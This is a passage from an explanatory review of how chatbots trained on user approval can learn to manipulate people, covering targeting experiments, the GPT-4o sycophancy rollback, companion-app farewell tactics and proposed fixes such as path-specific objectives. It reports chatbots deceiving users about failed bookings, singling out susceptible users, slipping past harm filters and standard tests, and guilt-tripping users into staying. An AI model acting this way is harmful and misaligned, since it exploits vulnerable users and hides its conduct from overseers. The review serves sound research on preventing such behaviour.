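In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The susceptible users, whose background notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, gave more sensible feedback.

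Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately.

An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3, while susceptible users do the opposite. With 2 per cent susceptible, the average ratings are:

- **Honest advice for everyone:** 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90
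- **Encouragement for everyone:** 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 8 = 3.10
- **A different reply for each group:** 8.00

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.1 points, but it raises each susceptible user's rating by 5 points without lowering anyone else's. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart therefore has an incentive to treat them differently, however small the susceptible group is. The main effect of a smaller group is that the chatbot has fewer chances to learn targeting during training.

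The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster when the notes no longer called susceptible users gullible. In these follow-up experiments, which had equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

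In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. Its mistakes in telling them apart reduced the harm to susceptible users but exposed other users to some of it.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Those tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. A system that also had data from a wristband would have more information for telling users apart. It might learn that reassurance works best on people whose pulse falls quickly after a compliment, though nobody has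 tested this.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem smaller than it was.

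The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, the chatbot received the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

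In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all. This is probably because a false confirmation is easier to recognise than a discouraging remark about the weather, which sounds like ordinary advice. The researchers had even told the filter that the user could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was a form of deception.

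The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. There it detected most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases the filter had let through. A stricter filter might help, but it would also remove more of the feedback the developer wanted to use.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect harm. The researchers asked a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 per cent were susceptible to write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a developer who looked only for openly malicious reasoning would have missed most of the harm. The reasoning may not reflect what produced the replies, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate users.

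### Were the simulated users too easy to exploit?

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the weakness into their simulated users by instructing a language model to approve of harmful replies, which the chatbot then learned to produce. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably turn out to be enjoyable.

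They reply that they were testing whether manipulation can emerge from this kind of training, not estimating how often it does. The 2 per cent result matters here because it means most users could give good feedback and the chatbot could still learn to exploit the rest. They also cite a separate experiment with human evaluators, in which training on approval led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

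The reply seems convincing that such behaviour can emerge, since at least one person in fifty probably rewards a chatbot for bad advice at some point. But the researchers tested the 2 per cent case only in therapy conversations, where the susceptible users rewarded bad advice consistently and the notes identified them. Real people are less consistent, and a chatbot may know little about them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of this behaviour a commercial chatbot would learn.

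### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

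The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards OpenAI already combined in training. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It thinks changes to how the model used memory and more recent data may also have contributed.

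OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users like being flattered, flattery improves both the training reward and the trial results. The expert testers were more useful because nobody had trained the model to please them in particular.

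This is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a company added user approval to its reward. It is only moderate evidence that the user ratings were responsible, because the account is the company's early assessment and doesn't compare the released model with one trained the same way without the ratings. The account also gives no sign that the model singled out susceptible users.

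OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could penalise flattery that people come to regret, but, like other long-term measures, it would also reward the chatbot for influencing what people later report.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers read the replies.

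Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a well-being service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

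| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

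All five tactics got people to send more messages, which the researchers attributed to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which the person had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied politely, as they might to a human.

A companion chatbot rewarded for conversation time or message count would gain from all five tactics. If it were rewarded for the user's mood instead, it might avoid pretending to grab her arm, since this annoyed people. It could still learn gentler ways to keep her talking if she felt better during the conversation than after it.

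The audit documents what the apps do but not why they do it. A developer may have written instructions to keep users talking, the companions may be imitating clingy characters from fiction, or training may have rewarded long conversations. In the experiment, the researchers chose the manipulative replies themselves. Neither the audit nor the experiment shows a system learning manipulation from reward.

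### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an assistant can sway people when it is told to. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants: one that tried to help, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one with the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

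Each person considered three imaginary situations, either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict. They rated four options before and after talking to the assistant. For the emotional problems, the best option was to deal with them actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

In the emotional cases, people moved towards a harmful option 12.8 per cent of the time with the helpful assistant, and 42.3 and 41.5 per cent of the time with the two manipulative ones, so the list of tactics added little. Shifts towards a harmful option were more common in purchases, at about 60 per cent with either manipulative assistant. For the helpful assistant on purchases, the paper gives two different figures, 28.3 and 35.8 per cent.

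Most people did not notice anything wrong. In the emotional cases, 86.4 per cent of those who used the first manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent for the assistant meant to help. Training on these judgements would have provided almost no signal against the manipulation.

This experiment doesn't show a system learning manipulation from reward either, because the researchers supplied the hidden aim. The choices were also imaginary, and people may resist more when their own money or relationships are at stake.

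Warnings during the conversation may protect people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, an added interface pointed out manipulative tactics and the incentives behind them, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim. But the warnings don't change the incentive. If a developer then trained the model on approval, it might learn tactics the interface doesn't detect, as the booking chatbot did with its filter.

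### Feeling better now and being better off later

A chatbot could use warmth, flattery or apparent neediness to earn good ratings and long conversations while harming its user's long-term well-being. Researchers call this *social reward hacking* in work on "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how AI should behave in relationships that can change what a person wants. Social reward hacking is possible only if what earns reward during a conversation differs from what helps the person later. Several trials have compared the two.

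In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotion and acted as if it were invested in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and distant.

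People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, by about 2.5 percentage points on the rating scale, but this advantage faded over the month. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their social health did not differ clearly either. Users did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful.

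People nevertheless became more attached to the warmer versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers classified 23 per cent of all participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

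In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement instead of warmth. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise or had already done it, so that agreement could be harmful.

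People felt better and more understood after sessions with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, but their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

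Other results are more mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who used a companion chatbot daily for three weeks did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from people who played word games, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested the Flourish app with students and found that it supported positive feelings but did not reduce negative ones, which suggests that a chatbot designed for well-being can do some lasting good.

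Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people. Because users chose how much to use the app, their circumstances may explain part of the link.

The two larger trials suggest that a chatbot can improve people's mood during a conversation without measurable benefit a few weeks later. The researchers set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so the trials show an opportunity for social reward hacking but do not show a chatbot learning to use it.

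Commercial models provide some indirect evidence. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on preferences from single conversations may be a cause. Companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training two copies of a model, only one with user ratings, and comparing how they treat the same people over several months. OpenAI reports that it tests many training changes separately before combining them, so a large company may already have suitable pairs of models.

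## When changing the person is acceptable

People go to therapists, teachers and meditation instructors because they want to change. A patient hopes to stop panicking in lifts, and a student hopes to enjoy books that bore her now. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing the user may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A rule against ever changing the user would forbid these systems along with the harmful ones.

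The office assistant also changes the accountant when it teaches her not to care about deadlines. A good therapist might differ from it because the patient agreed to the change, the therapist works openly, the patient approves of the result, and the patient ends up better able to act. Each of these is a sensible test, but none is enough alone.

### Consent and openness

Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, separates influence from manipulation with two examples. Suppose you have told a friend that you want to run more but don't like running alone. One morning she invites you for a run, and you go. She has influenced you, but you know why she invited you, and the goal is yours. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by lying to make him jealous and hiding his reasons.

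Farina adopts the philosopher Michael Klenk's view that manipulation occurs when an injustice causes someone to have beliefs, desires or emotions she would not otherwise have had. This can happen without intent, as when someone spreads rumours without caring whether they are true. This matters for a system that learns by trial and error, because the company may have no secret plan to reveal. A company that rewards an assistant for keeping users' stress low, and never checks how it does so, could still be manipulating people through carelessness.

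Consent has to cover the particular change. The accountant agreed to have less stress, but that doesn't mean she agreed to lose interest in her work. Farina also objects when a user knows that software is reading her emotions but doesn't know what it predicts from them or why.

More specific consent doesn't always settle the matter. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against something she asked for. Consent is not always necessary either, since it's acceptable to teach small children to read even though they don't agree to it in advance.

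Telling people that a system is influencing them gives them a chance to object, but it may not weaken the influence. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that a rational explanation can do much to correct an emotional state. They cite a study in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't, and a formal proof that a flattering chatbot can draw even a perfectly rational user into delusion despite a warning. Even if the office assistant announced every morning that it would praise the accountant for leaving work unfinished, the praise might still change her.

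### Approval after the change

In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant learns to maximise her future satisfaction. It finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Her later approval is not enough to show that this assistant served her well. The assistant produced that approval, so it is not independent evidence that the change was good.

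How someone came to approve of a change can be better evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, includes instructions for judging whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. Under these instructions, a chatbot has not distorted her values if it helped her put into words what she already valued, or if she changed her view because it corrected a factual mistake. Suppose the office assistant tells the accountant that nobody reads the quarterly figures. If this is true, she has a good reason to worry less. If it is false, her stress may fall by the same amount, but the assistant has deceived her.

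Under the instructions, a conversation is also acceptable if the user considers the chatbot's view but forms her own conclusions. This is harder to judge from a transcript, because a user can sincerely believe a conclusion is her own when the chatbot led her to it.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers and economists discussed this kind of approval long before chatbots. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster calls preferences formed this way "adaptive preferences". If we judge an outcome only by whether people get what they want, the fox, who no longer wants the grapes, loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

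According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks the fox adapts unconsciously, as his mind reacts to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster adds that if preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could no longer decide what to do by aiming to satisfy people's preferences. Similarly, a system that could adapt the accountant to any workload would not need to reduce the workload.

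The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to whole lives. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen thinks it absurd to say that this person is doing well. People in hopeless positions also learn to desire only what they can get, so fulfilling their few desires is no great success. Sen points out that someone can say without contradiction that she still values something she has learned to be happy without.

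In the fable, nobody gains when the fox changes his mind about the grapes, but the office assistant earns more reward when the accountant stops wanting something it has not given her. It therefore has an incentive to make her stop wanting it.

People can reduce a desire without deceiving themselves, unlike the fox. In one of the quotations that open Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes. Someone might use meditation to care less about promotion while seeing clearly what promotion would bring. The accountant could likewise decide to care less about deadlines. It would matter that she made the decision and that her beliefs about her job were true.

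### The experience machine

A different argument concerns feelings rather than wants. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend when you are actually floating in a tank. You choose experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly between choices, and while inside you don't know that none of it is real. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life and expects most people would not.

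Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. We want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine is not brave, kind or witty. And we want contact with a reality that people did not make. He adds that a second machine, which turned you into the person you wished to be, would not remove the objection, because nobody would use it and then enter the first.

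In 1989 Nozick added that we want our important emotions to fit the facts. An artist who takes pride in her work would not have a wonderful life if her critics and friends were only pretending to admire it, even if she never found out. The accountant's calm fits the facts if her manager has moved some of her work. Her pride in leaving work unfinished fits them much less if it rests on the assistant's empty praise.

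Nozick also observes that most people would prefer a life of growing happiness to one of declining happiness, even if the total were the same. A system that discounts later rewards ranks the declining life higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, daily rewards of 40, 60 and 80 add up to 158.8, while 80, 60 and 40 add up to 166.4.

The thought experiment is a good argument against a reward based only on feelings, at least for readers who would refuse the machine. It doesn't show how much feelings should count, and some people may refuse only because the machine is strange. Nozick accepts that using it for a while might be harmless or even useful, so the argument gives little reason to object to an evening of calming music.

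### Being better able to act

Sen instead looks at what people can do and be, such as whether they can eat well or appear in public without shame. He calls the ability to achieve such things a "capability". By this test, therapy succeeds if the patient can use lifts again, whatever she says about her mood. The accountant who no longer minds missing deadlines may sleep better, but she may also lose her job and the choices that depend on it.

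The capability test has the advantage of not needing approval from the person the system has changed. But it fits some good changes badly. A chatbot that comforts a dying man may not enable him to do anything he couldn't do before. A woman who enters a convent deliberately gives up many options, and she may be right to do so.

Abilities can also conflict. Sen notes that one life is plainly better than another if it contains more of something valuable and no less of anything else. When each life is better in some way, as when one has better sleep and the other has better job prospects, someone has to decide how much each thing matters.

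Since each test misses something, it seems sensible to use several together. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over what people want, the more it needs safeguards such as disclosure, a way to reverse the change, approval on reflection and independent measures of well-being. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right limit on how much a system changes someone depends on the setting. An educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. Such a limit would catch an assistant that changes people far more than a tutor would, but it could miss small changes that are still bad.

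### When the standard of evaluation changes

Alice's two requests conflict because she judges the same meal differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues model this mathematically as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function.

The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. When the system acts, both the outside world and θ can change. The person may therefore judge later actions by a different standard, possibly because of what the system did.

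A policy is optimal by the standard θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal by every standard the person could come to hold. In that case, someone must decide which standard to use before the AI can maximise reward.

They illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising and full of energy, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her.

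The numbers are the same as in the earlier example of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, yet influence seems welcome in one and objectionable in the other. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure alone may not be enough to identify the correct behaviour. A developer could in principle add whatever distinguishes the cases, such as whether the content is true, but would have to know what to add.

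### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which standard counts. The table applies each to Diana, who starts out tired.

| Objective | Standard that judges each step | Nudges Diana? | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she holds at that step | Yes, over three steps or more | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The one she holds at the end | Yes | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
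| Initial reward | The one she holds at the start | No | It locks in her first views and can still leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have held by then if the system had done nothing | No | It gives up on helping her views improve further, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she holds at that step, but the system may not alter how her standards develop | No | It often leaves little to do except nothing |
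| Myopic reward | The one she holds now, looking one step ahead | No | Some harmful influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone must choose, and pursuing that standard can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could reach | No | It often allows only inaction |

Because both cases have the same numbers, none of the objectives nudges Diana off the couch without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The privileged reward could avoid this only if the designers chose a separate standard for each case.

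Some of these objectives resemble existing methods. Carroll and colleagues liken the real-time reward objective to recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, because users click on what they want at the time. They liken the final reward objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it.

A system that optimises for a person's initial reward gains nothing from changing the person's standards, because it never uses them again, but this approach can still go wrong. In one of two examples from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at the start and then optimises for it. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

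In the other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. A system that follows his initial standard still pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10. His case also counts against relying on consent, because he would have agreed to this at the start.

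### Changes that every standard accepts

ParetoUD takes its name from "unambiguous desirability", which Carroll and colleagues propose as a way to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standard θ. Every version of the person must consider the policy at least as good as having the system do nothing. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD chooses one that no other passing policy beats by some standard while matching it by the rest. The reasoning resembles Sen's comparison of two lives, with a person's possible standards in place of the things she values.

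The rule ensures that no version of the person expects to be worse off than if the system had done nothing, but it also lets any one version veto a policy. The tired Diana rates each nudge 110 points worse than being left alone, so every policy that includes a nudge fails. Inaction always passes, and in this example it is the only policy that does.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers might ask whether to build it at all. This seems too strict as a general standard, since it would also rule out a human trainer talking a reluctant client into a run. They also note that people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

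Inaction can also be hard to define. Once the accountant has used the office assistant for six months, inaction could mean that the assistant stops producing output or that the company never installed it. The accountant's attitudes would probably differ between the two cases.

### The accountant under three objectives

Suppose the assistant can choose to do nothing for thirty days, reduce the accountant's workload, or teach her not to care about deadlines. The invented numbers below show how she would rate each day by her present standard and by the standard she would have if she stopped caring.

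| Option | Daily rating while she cares | Daily rating once she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 |
| Reduce her workload | 60 | 60 |
| Teach indifference | 10 | 80 |

Initial reward scores all thirty days by her present standard. Reducing her workload scores 1,800, doing nothing scores 1,200, and teaching her indifference scores 300, so the assistant reduces her workload.

Final reward scores the whole month by the standard she holds at the end. If the assistant teaches her indifference, she rates the month at 80 a day, or 2,400 in total. The other two options leave her standard as it was and score 1,800 and 1,200. The assistant therefore teaches indifference, and at the end she agrees that it chose well.

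ParetoUD rules out teaching indifference, because it scores 900 points below doing nothing by her present standard. Reducing her workload scores better than doing nothing by both standards, so the assistant does that.

Initial reward and ParetoUD both give the right answer here, but small changes to the story can make them give the wrong one. Suppose the accountant believes that one missed deadline would make her worthless, and the third option is to help her overcome this belief. She might rate that help at 10 a day now and 80 afterwards, as in the table. Both objectives would then reject help that a good therapist would offer.

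ParetoUD can also block the workload reduction. Suppose an indifferent accountant wouldn't mind the extra work and would miss the overtime pay, so she would rate a lighter workload at 35 a day. By her standard, the reduction scores 1,050 and doing nothing scores 1,200. The assistant must then leave the workload alone, even though the accountant isn't indifferent now and would become so only through the assistant's actions.

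### Feelings that seem to be one's own

Carroll and colleagues' model treats emotions as one part of a person's standard of judgement. Farina explains why this part matters so much for autonomy, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotions influence how people reflect on what to do.
3. AI systems can therefore interfere with this reflection.
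4. Being able to reflect in this way is part of what justifies calling someone autonomous.

Such systems can therefore reduce people's autonomy. Farina defends the second step under two views of emotion. On the stronger view, a moral judgement is an emotion, and people find reasons for it afterwards, so whoever controls the emotion controls the judgement. On the weaker view, emotions make people aware of what they value, so changing an emotion can change which values they notice when they decide.

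Farina's argument shows that interference can happen to some people in some cases, and Farina claims no more than that. The same premises can also support intervention. A panic attack interferes with reflection too, so a system that ends one may restore a person's autonomy. Farina accepts that influencing emotions can help in health settings, where someone may want to be steered away from a feeling she cannot control.

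Farina also describes a dilemma for emotion recognition. Systems that know too little about people's feelings make bad predictions, but fixing that would give them enough knowledge to manipulate people more effectively. A learning system may not need to know much to manipulate someone, however. If teaching the accountant indifference reliably lowers her stress reading, the assistant can learn to do it without an accurate picture of her feelings.

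Ifländer and colleagues propose the term "affective safety" for dealing with the risks that AI systems pose because people have emotions. By their definition, an effect on someone's emotional life can be harmful even if she doesn't recognise the harm. They compare affective self-alienation, in which a system gradually reshapes a person's feelings, with adaptive preferences. The difference is that in self-alienation the system changes her feelings directly, rather than through her beliefs or the options open to her.

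The new feelings can then seem entirely authentic to her. Tasting the grapes might correct the fox's false belief about them, but the accountant may have no false belief to correct. She may only care less about her work than she used to. Ifländer and colleagues therefore argue that developers cannot rely only on what users report at the time.

This is a plausible account of how harm could go unnoticed, but it could also justify dismissing anything a contented person says. People often come to care less about work for good reasons, such as having a child. If the accountant says she is happier now, she may be right. Evidence other than her present feelings would help show whether she was harmed, including what the assistant said to her, what she wrote about her job before she used the assistant, and whether she keeps the new attitude after learning how it came about.

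### Distress that nobody can fix

Relief from distress is good for a person even when nothing else in her life improves. Sen has no doubt that happiness is valuable, but denies that it is the only thing that matters. Nozick leaves aside whether the experience machine would be better than a life of torture. Someone in severe, incurable pain might reasonably choose the machine.

Some situations, such as a death in the family, cannot be changed. Elster's chapter opens with the prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change and courage to change what one can. Beside it is La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which he ends by asking whether it wasn't better for the fox to dismiss the grapes than to complain.

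Even when a problem can be solved, calming someone may be the first step. The accountant might need a quiet evening before she can face a difficult conversation with her manager. An assistant that refused to soothe her until her workload fell would be unkind and less useful.

Deciding which situations cannot change is difficult. An assistant rewarded for lowering measured stress gets the same reward for easing the accountant's grief as for making an avoidable workload bearable. If soothing her is quicker than reducing the workload, the assistant also has a reason to treat the workload as fixed, and her employer may readily agree. Soothing is easier to justify when she has asked for it, its effects wear off, and someone who does not benefit from her being calm has checked whether the cause can be removed.

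## Methods for removing the incentive

Even when the unacceptable changes to a person have been identified, a system can still gain by causing them. Developers can try to remove that gain, and governments can forbid some systems. In the experiments described earlier, context swapping, short horizons and filtered training data only partly solved the problem. Many of the other methods come from work on recommenders, where any deliberate influence on the user's mind is unwelcome, so they need changes before they suit a system meant to make someone feel better.

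### Ignoring gains that come through the person

Farquhar and colleagues explain why it can be hard to write a reward for a delicate part of the world. For example, there may be no ethical way to rank a person's possible political beliefs, and deliberately moving a share price may be illegal. Their method, called a path-specific objective, keeps the original reward but doesn't count what an action earns by changing the delicate part.

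In the paper's main example, a system wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works but earns only 1 point, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The system can push the person into the river, which earns no points itself but clears the path. An ordinary RL system does this and collects 10 points.

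A developer could fix this by subtracting 11 points for pushing, so that the plan earns −1. That works because everyone knows that pushing people into rivers is bad. Listing a penalty for every bad way to influence someone's beliefs is much harder.

Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and then taking the short path earns nothing, so the system takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the system may use the short path. When the researchers made the system act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the short path, earning 1.43 points on average.

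In general, the method gives an action *a* the score

E[U with Z as it would be under ā],

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part of the world and ā is a default action, such as doing nothing. Everything except Z follows from *a*.

The developer has to estimate what Z would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its present value. Freezing is the simplest, but it suits only states that change slowly. If a developer froze the accountant's stress at its value in the last week of the quarter, the assistant would treat her as equally stressed in the quiet weeks that follow. The estimate also must not depend on the action under evaluation, because that dependence would restore the incentive.

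The researchers tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. Interests changed less than under ordinary training, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Interests still changed because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted them.

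The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove this.

### The office assistant under this rule

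Farquhar and colleagues' standard version removes every influence on the delicate part, including indirect influence through the rest of the world. If the developers treated the accountant's feelings as the delicate part, reducing her workload would earn the same 40 points a day as doing nothing.

The general definition lets developers choose which arrows in the diagram count. For the office assistant, they could keep the path from her situation to her feelings and remove the direct arrows from the assistant's actions to her feelings, her attitudes and the reading. With the earlier invented numbers, the totals over 30 days become:

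| Route | Ordinary reward | Reward without the direct arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Fix the workload | 2,010 | **2,010** |
| Soothe her | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Time the reading | 1,950 | 1,200 |
| Teach indifference | **2,225** | 1,200 |

The rule also removes the 75 points that the assistant could add by timing its readings during the three-day wait for the workload fix.

The developers still need a fairly long horizon, because no route earns more than 40 a day in the first three days. But a longer horizon no longer makes it worthwhile to teach the accountant to be indifferent, so they can lengthen it with less worry.

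These results depend on a causal model of the accountant that would be hard to build. Suppose the assistant moves some of her work and sends reassuring messages on the same day, and her stress reading falls from 60 to 25. The developers need to know what the reading would have been without the messages. If it would have fallen to 30 but the model estimates 27, the assistant earns three points for the messages, and training will reinforce them. Farquhar and colleagues note that for their standard version, experiments alone cannot answer such questions beyond a single time step. Developers would need a simulation or further assumptions, and they would also need to observe psychological states, at least in part.

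The rule also discourages some good behaviour. Advice works by changing the accountant's beliefs, so the developers may have removed the path that would reward the assistant for persuading her to talk to her manager herself. The assistant would then earn more reward by going to the manager without her.

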